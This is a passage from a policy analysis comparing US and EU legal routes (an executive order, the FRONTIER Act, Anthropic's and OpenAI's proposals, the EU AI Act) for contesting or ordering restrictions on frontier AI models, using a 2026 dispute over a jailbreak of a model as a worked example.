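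The order gives a developer no way to contest any of this, so the developer's only formal option is to stay out of the framework. It sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision and does not require reasons, although officials may share test results "as appropriate". Under a closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept a model for 60 days instead of 30.

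Staying out of the voluntary framework may be risky. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls this a "stark contradiction". The action contradicts the order's spirit more than its wording, because the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But the center has good grounds for calling the framework voluntary in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already said that the order created an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

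Developers may have other reasons to join. Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says participants may get closer cooperation on security but may also face more probing questions about their training data and test results.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one of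 them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". That document may include a procedure for resolving disagreements, but a developer might have to join the framework before it could find out.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also publish the procedure for challenging a result without revealing the tests. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban would matter in a dispute because it would exclude foreign government testers such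 as Britain's AI Security Institute, which belonged to neither side and found a jailbreak of Fable 5 before the model's release.

A developer can still challenge a measure in court if it rests on some other law. On 28 August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling came about six months after the dispute began. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of challenge.

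### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses, and it could be set to apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. If the Act had been in force in June 2026, the Secretary could have limited Fable 5 to vetted customers until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

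The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction.

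The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate". It also has no rule for classified evidence at the hearing, so on a literal reading the government would have to show the company findings like the NSA's or not rely on them.

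After the hearing, or if the developer doesn't ask for one in time, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days. The order would require a written finding with supporting facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would need a new finding each time. The developer could ask the Secretary to rescind either kind of order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

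These deadlines have some force because the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and only after deciding any hearing request. If the Secretary never reaches a decision, the provisional order expires on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts.

The hearing itself is less convincing, partly because the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer and could choose an employee of the department that issued the order. When a pilot challenges an emergency order, by contrast, judges at a separate agency hear the case. Section 8 does not require an independent test of the model. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for one, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

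Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a judge might never examine a provisional order that the Secretary withdrew or let lapse. Forty-five days is a long time for a frontier model, since it is between half and four-fifths of the time between recent versions of Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days but would have no deadline for ruling, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. This usually means that an official ignored important evidence or explained the decision poorly, so a judge who merely thought the Secretary was probably wrong would have to uphold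 the order. One argument for this caution is that lifting an order too early could expose the public to an attack. That argument would be stronger if someone neutral had already examined the evidence.

The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The session ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

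### The June dispute on the bill's timetable

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had served Anthropic with a provisional order on 12 June 2026. The table shows the latest date for each step, depending on when Anthropic asked for a hearing. The last row assumes that Lutnick issued a final order on the day of his decision and did not renew it.

| Step | Anthropic applies at once | Anthropic applies on the last day |
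|---|---|---|
| Request for a hearing | 12 June | 22 June |
| Decision after the hearing | 12 July | 22 July |
| Provisional order lapses if there is no final order | 19 July | 27 July |
| Final order lapses | 10 October | 20 October |

The government withdrew its controls on 30 June, after 18 days. If Lutnick had used all the time the bill allows, the hearing would have ended at least 12 days later. He could have decided sooner, and the two sides could have kept negotiating in the meantime. But a procedure meant for emergencies should not take longer than improvised talks did.

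A request to rescind the order would have been quicker. If Anthropic had filed one on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to answer by 26 June, the day he let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. But the bill doesn't require a hearing on such a request or put the burden of proof on the government.

A final order could also have outlasted the product, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, more than a month before the earlier of the two October dates. Unless an order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its weights or outputs. This would stop a developer from evading an order by renaming a model, but it could keep a repaired version off the market until the Secretary exempted it.

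Under the bill, the public would have learned more than it did in June. The bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and to publish the reasons for rescinding one, with sensitive details removed. Lutnick would have had to explain on 30 June whether the new safeguard had removed a real danger. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might still have had to rely on press reports while the order was in force.

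### Would the jailbreak have met the definition?

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. It must also result from one of several causes. The most relevant here is a model giving someone assistance that is "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyberweapon.

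The government would have struggled to meet this test on the published evidence. According to Anthropic, the demonstration had found only minor flaws that were already public. Officials would have needed to explain how the bypass could plausibly lead to something like a long regional power failure. The NSA's unpublished findings might have helped them do so, and they would have needed only a preliminary determination for the first 45 days.

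Anthropic would have replied that other models could produce the same demonstration. The bill leaves it unclear whether that would be a defence. Help from a model that anybody can buy is arguably "publicly available". But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). This suggests the drafters did not want the availability of the same output from another model to count as a defence.

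If competitors' models count as the baseline for marginal risk, the whole industry could become more dangerous while each company claimed that its own model added little risk. If they don't count, a Secretary could suspend one company's model for an ability that all its competitors sell. Congress should specify in the text whether they count, because disputes about marginal risk will often depend on it.

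The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be present or near, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might read the phrase more strictly. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the danger against the cost of withdrawing the model.

In June, the government said it feared that foreign military intelligence might use the models. That fear fits the definition poorly, because spies can do great harm by stealing secrets without injuring anyone or destroying property. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce could argue that an export control rests on a different ground and send another letter like the one in June. Anthropic could then sue, arguing that the jailbreak was the real reason, and the officials' public statements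 would help its case.

### Licensed verifiers

The bill would also create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices under a licence from the Commerce Department. A developer would have to hire one only if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months.

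If an IVO decided that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to Commerce and the developer. The developer would have seven days to say how it would respond, and the IVO another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. Commerce would receive both views within 21 days of the developer getting the report. If the IVO concluded that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

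This part of the bill comes closest to a science court's exchange of claims. An emergency hearing would go better if an organisation that already knew the model had written up its findings. Commerce could also require an extra assessment at any time to check earlier results. But section 8 gives the IVO no role in the hearing, and nobody rules on disagreements between an IVO and a developer.

The developer would choose its own IVO from those with a licence, much as factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who misreported their pollution. The bill tries to prevent such misreporting by having Commerce write rules on conflicts of interest and requiring it to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO would therefore have reason to be strict, but also to agree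 with Commerce, which controls its licence and may be a party to the dispute.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. But the emergency powers would apply as soon as the bill became law, so the first disputes would probably take place without IVO reports.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic would prefer a judge to decide whether to block a model. Under the company's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators who had tested the model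 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

Under this procedure, Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter in June. The model would have stayed on sale until Commerce persuaded a judge. Anthropic would have had the independent decision-maker it lacked, though probably one who knew little about AI. Federal judges can appoint their own technical experts, but they seldom do.

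Safety advocates strongly criticised the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. In the calculation of when to restrict a model, that would mean counting *C*, the harm from withholding a safe model, while ignoring *H*, the harm from a dangerous one. The omission is less extreme because the court could issue an order only if it found a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, but the judge should still have to weigh both harms.

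Other critics focused on the evaluators, who could certify themselves and take the developer's money as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the rules became outdated. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now.

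After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, accepts that it comes from a company that a capricious government had targeted. After the events of June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But it also earns money every day that a disputed model stays on sale, so it is not impartial about how hard it should be to get an order against one.

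The two bills differ most in who bears the risk while the case is pending. Under the FRONTIER Act it is the developer, because the order takes effect first, while under Anthropic's draft it is the public. Temporary restraining orders, which federal courts can already issue, could narrow this difference. A judge can grant one within a day or two, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. A law could let Commerce obtain one on preliminary evidence and require the court to hear both sides before it expires.

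### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's policy blueprint would give the government a fixed time to test a new model before release, but no power to veto it. The deadline would protect developers from an open-ended delay like the one OpenAI faced in June, when it didn't know how long the government would want to limit access to GPT-5.6.

The blueprint would produce evidence earlier than the other proposals, while a release is still easy to postpone, but it would not settle a disagreement about that evidence. If the testers reported a serious danger on the last day, the developer could reject their findings and release the model anyway. Officials who wanted to stop the release would need another power, and they might turn to export controls again. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress may have to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with required disclosure,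 court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to start an investigation, through a scientific panel of up to 60 members. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, selects them for their technical expertise, and they serve renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and not take instructions from anyone.

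If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The panel can do this without being consulted first, which is an advantage over American advisory committees, which generally have to wait for the agency to consult them. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and the panel depends on the Commission to demand information from a developer.

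The Commission can investigate with or without an alert. It can require documents and evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Where necessary, it can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

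Systemic risk is a broader standard than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risk. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread on a large scale. It requires no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Commission could therefore act on a fear of foreign spying, which fits the American definition poorly, but developers would find it harder to know what they had to disprove.

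Before the Commission imposes a measure, the developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must state the exact grounds for its decision. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. The talks over Fable 5 similarly ended with promises from Anthropic, but no formal decision explained them.

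A developer that loses has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Such cases usually take more than a year, by which time the model would be obsolete. The court's president can suspend a measure much sooner if the developer has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The developer can therefore go to a judge from the first day of a restriction, which it could not do under the FRONTIER Act. However, the judge would be reviewing evidence from the Commission, which would have investigated the model, chosen the testers and made the decision.

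The law sets no deadline for the Commission to answer an alert or finish an evaluation. If these rules had applied to Fable 5 on 12 June and the Commission had proposed an ordinary restriction that day, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to respond. Any testing would have taken extra time.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. It had already obtained some cooperation without them. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

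### Who decides, and how fast

The table compares the existing routes and the proposals, including what happens to the model in the meantime.

| Route | Who decides | Standard | Time limits | The model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director decides which models it covers | A classified threshold for cyber ability | Up to 30 days of early access; none for resolving a disagreement | Developer delays release voluntarily |
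| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary; a court only after a final order | Imminent catastrophic risk, with "adequate evidence" at the hearing | Hearing decision within 30 days of the request; provisional order ends by day 45 | Restricted |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | Foreseeable and imminent risk, with no deference to Commerce | Depends on the court | On sale until the court blocks it |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer, after government tests | None that can block a release | Fixed period for testing | Developer may release it despite the findings |
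| EU AI Act | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Systemic risk | At least 10 working days to respond, unless urgent; none for the decision | On sale until the Commission acts |
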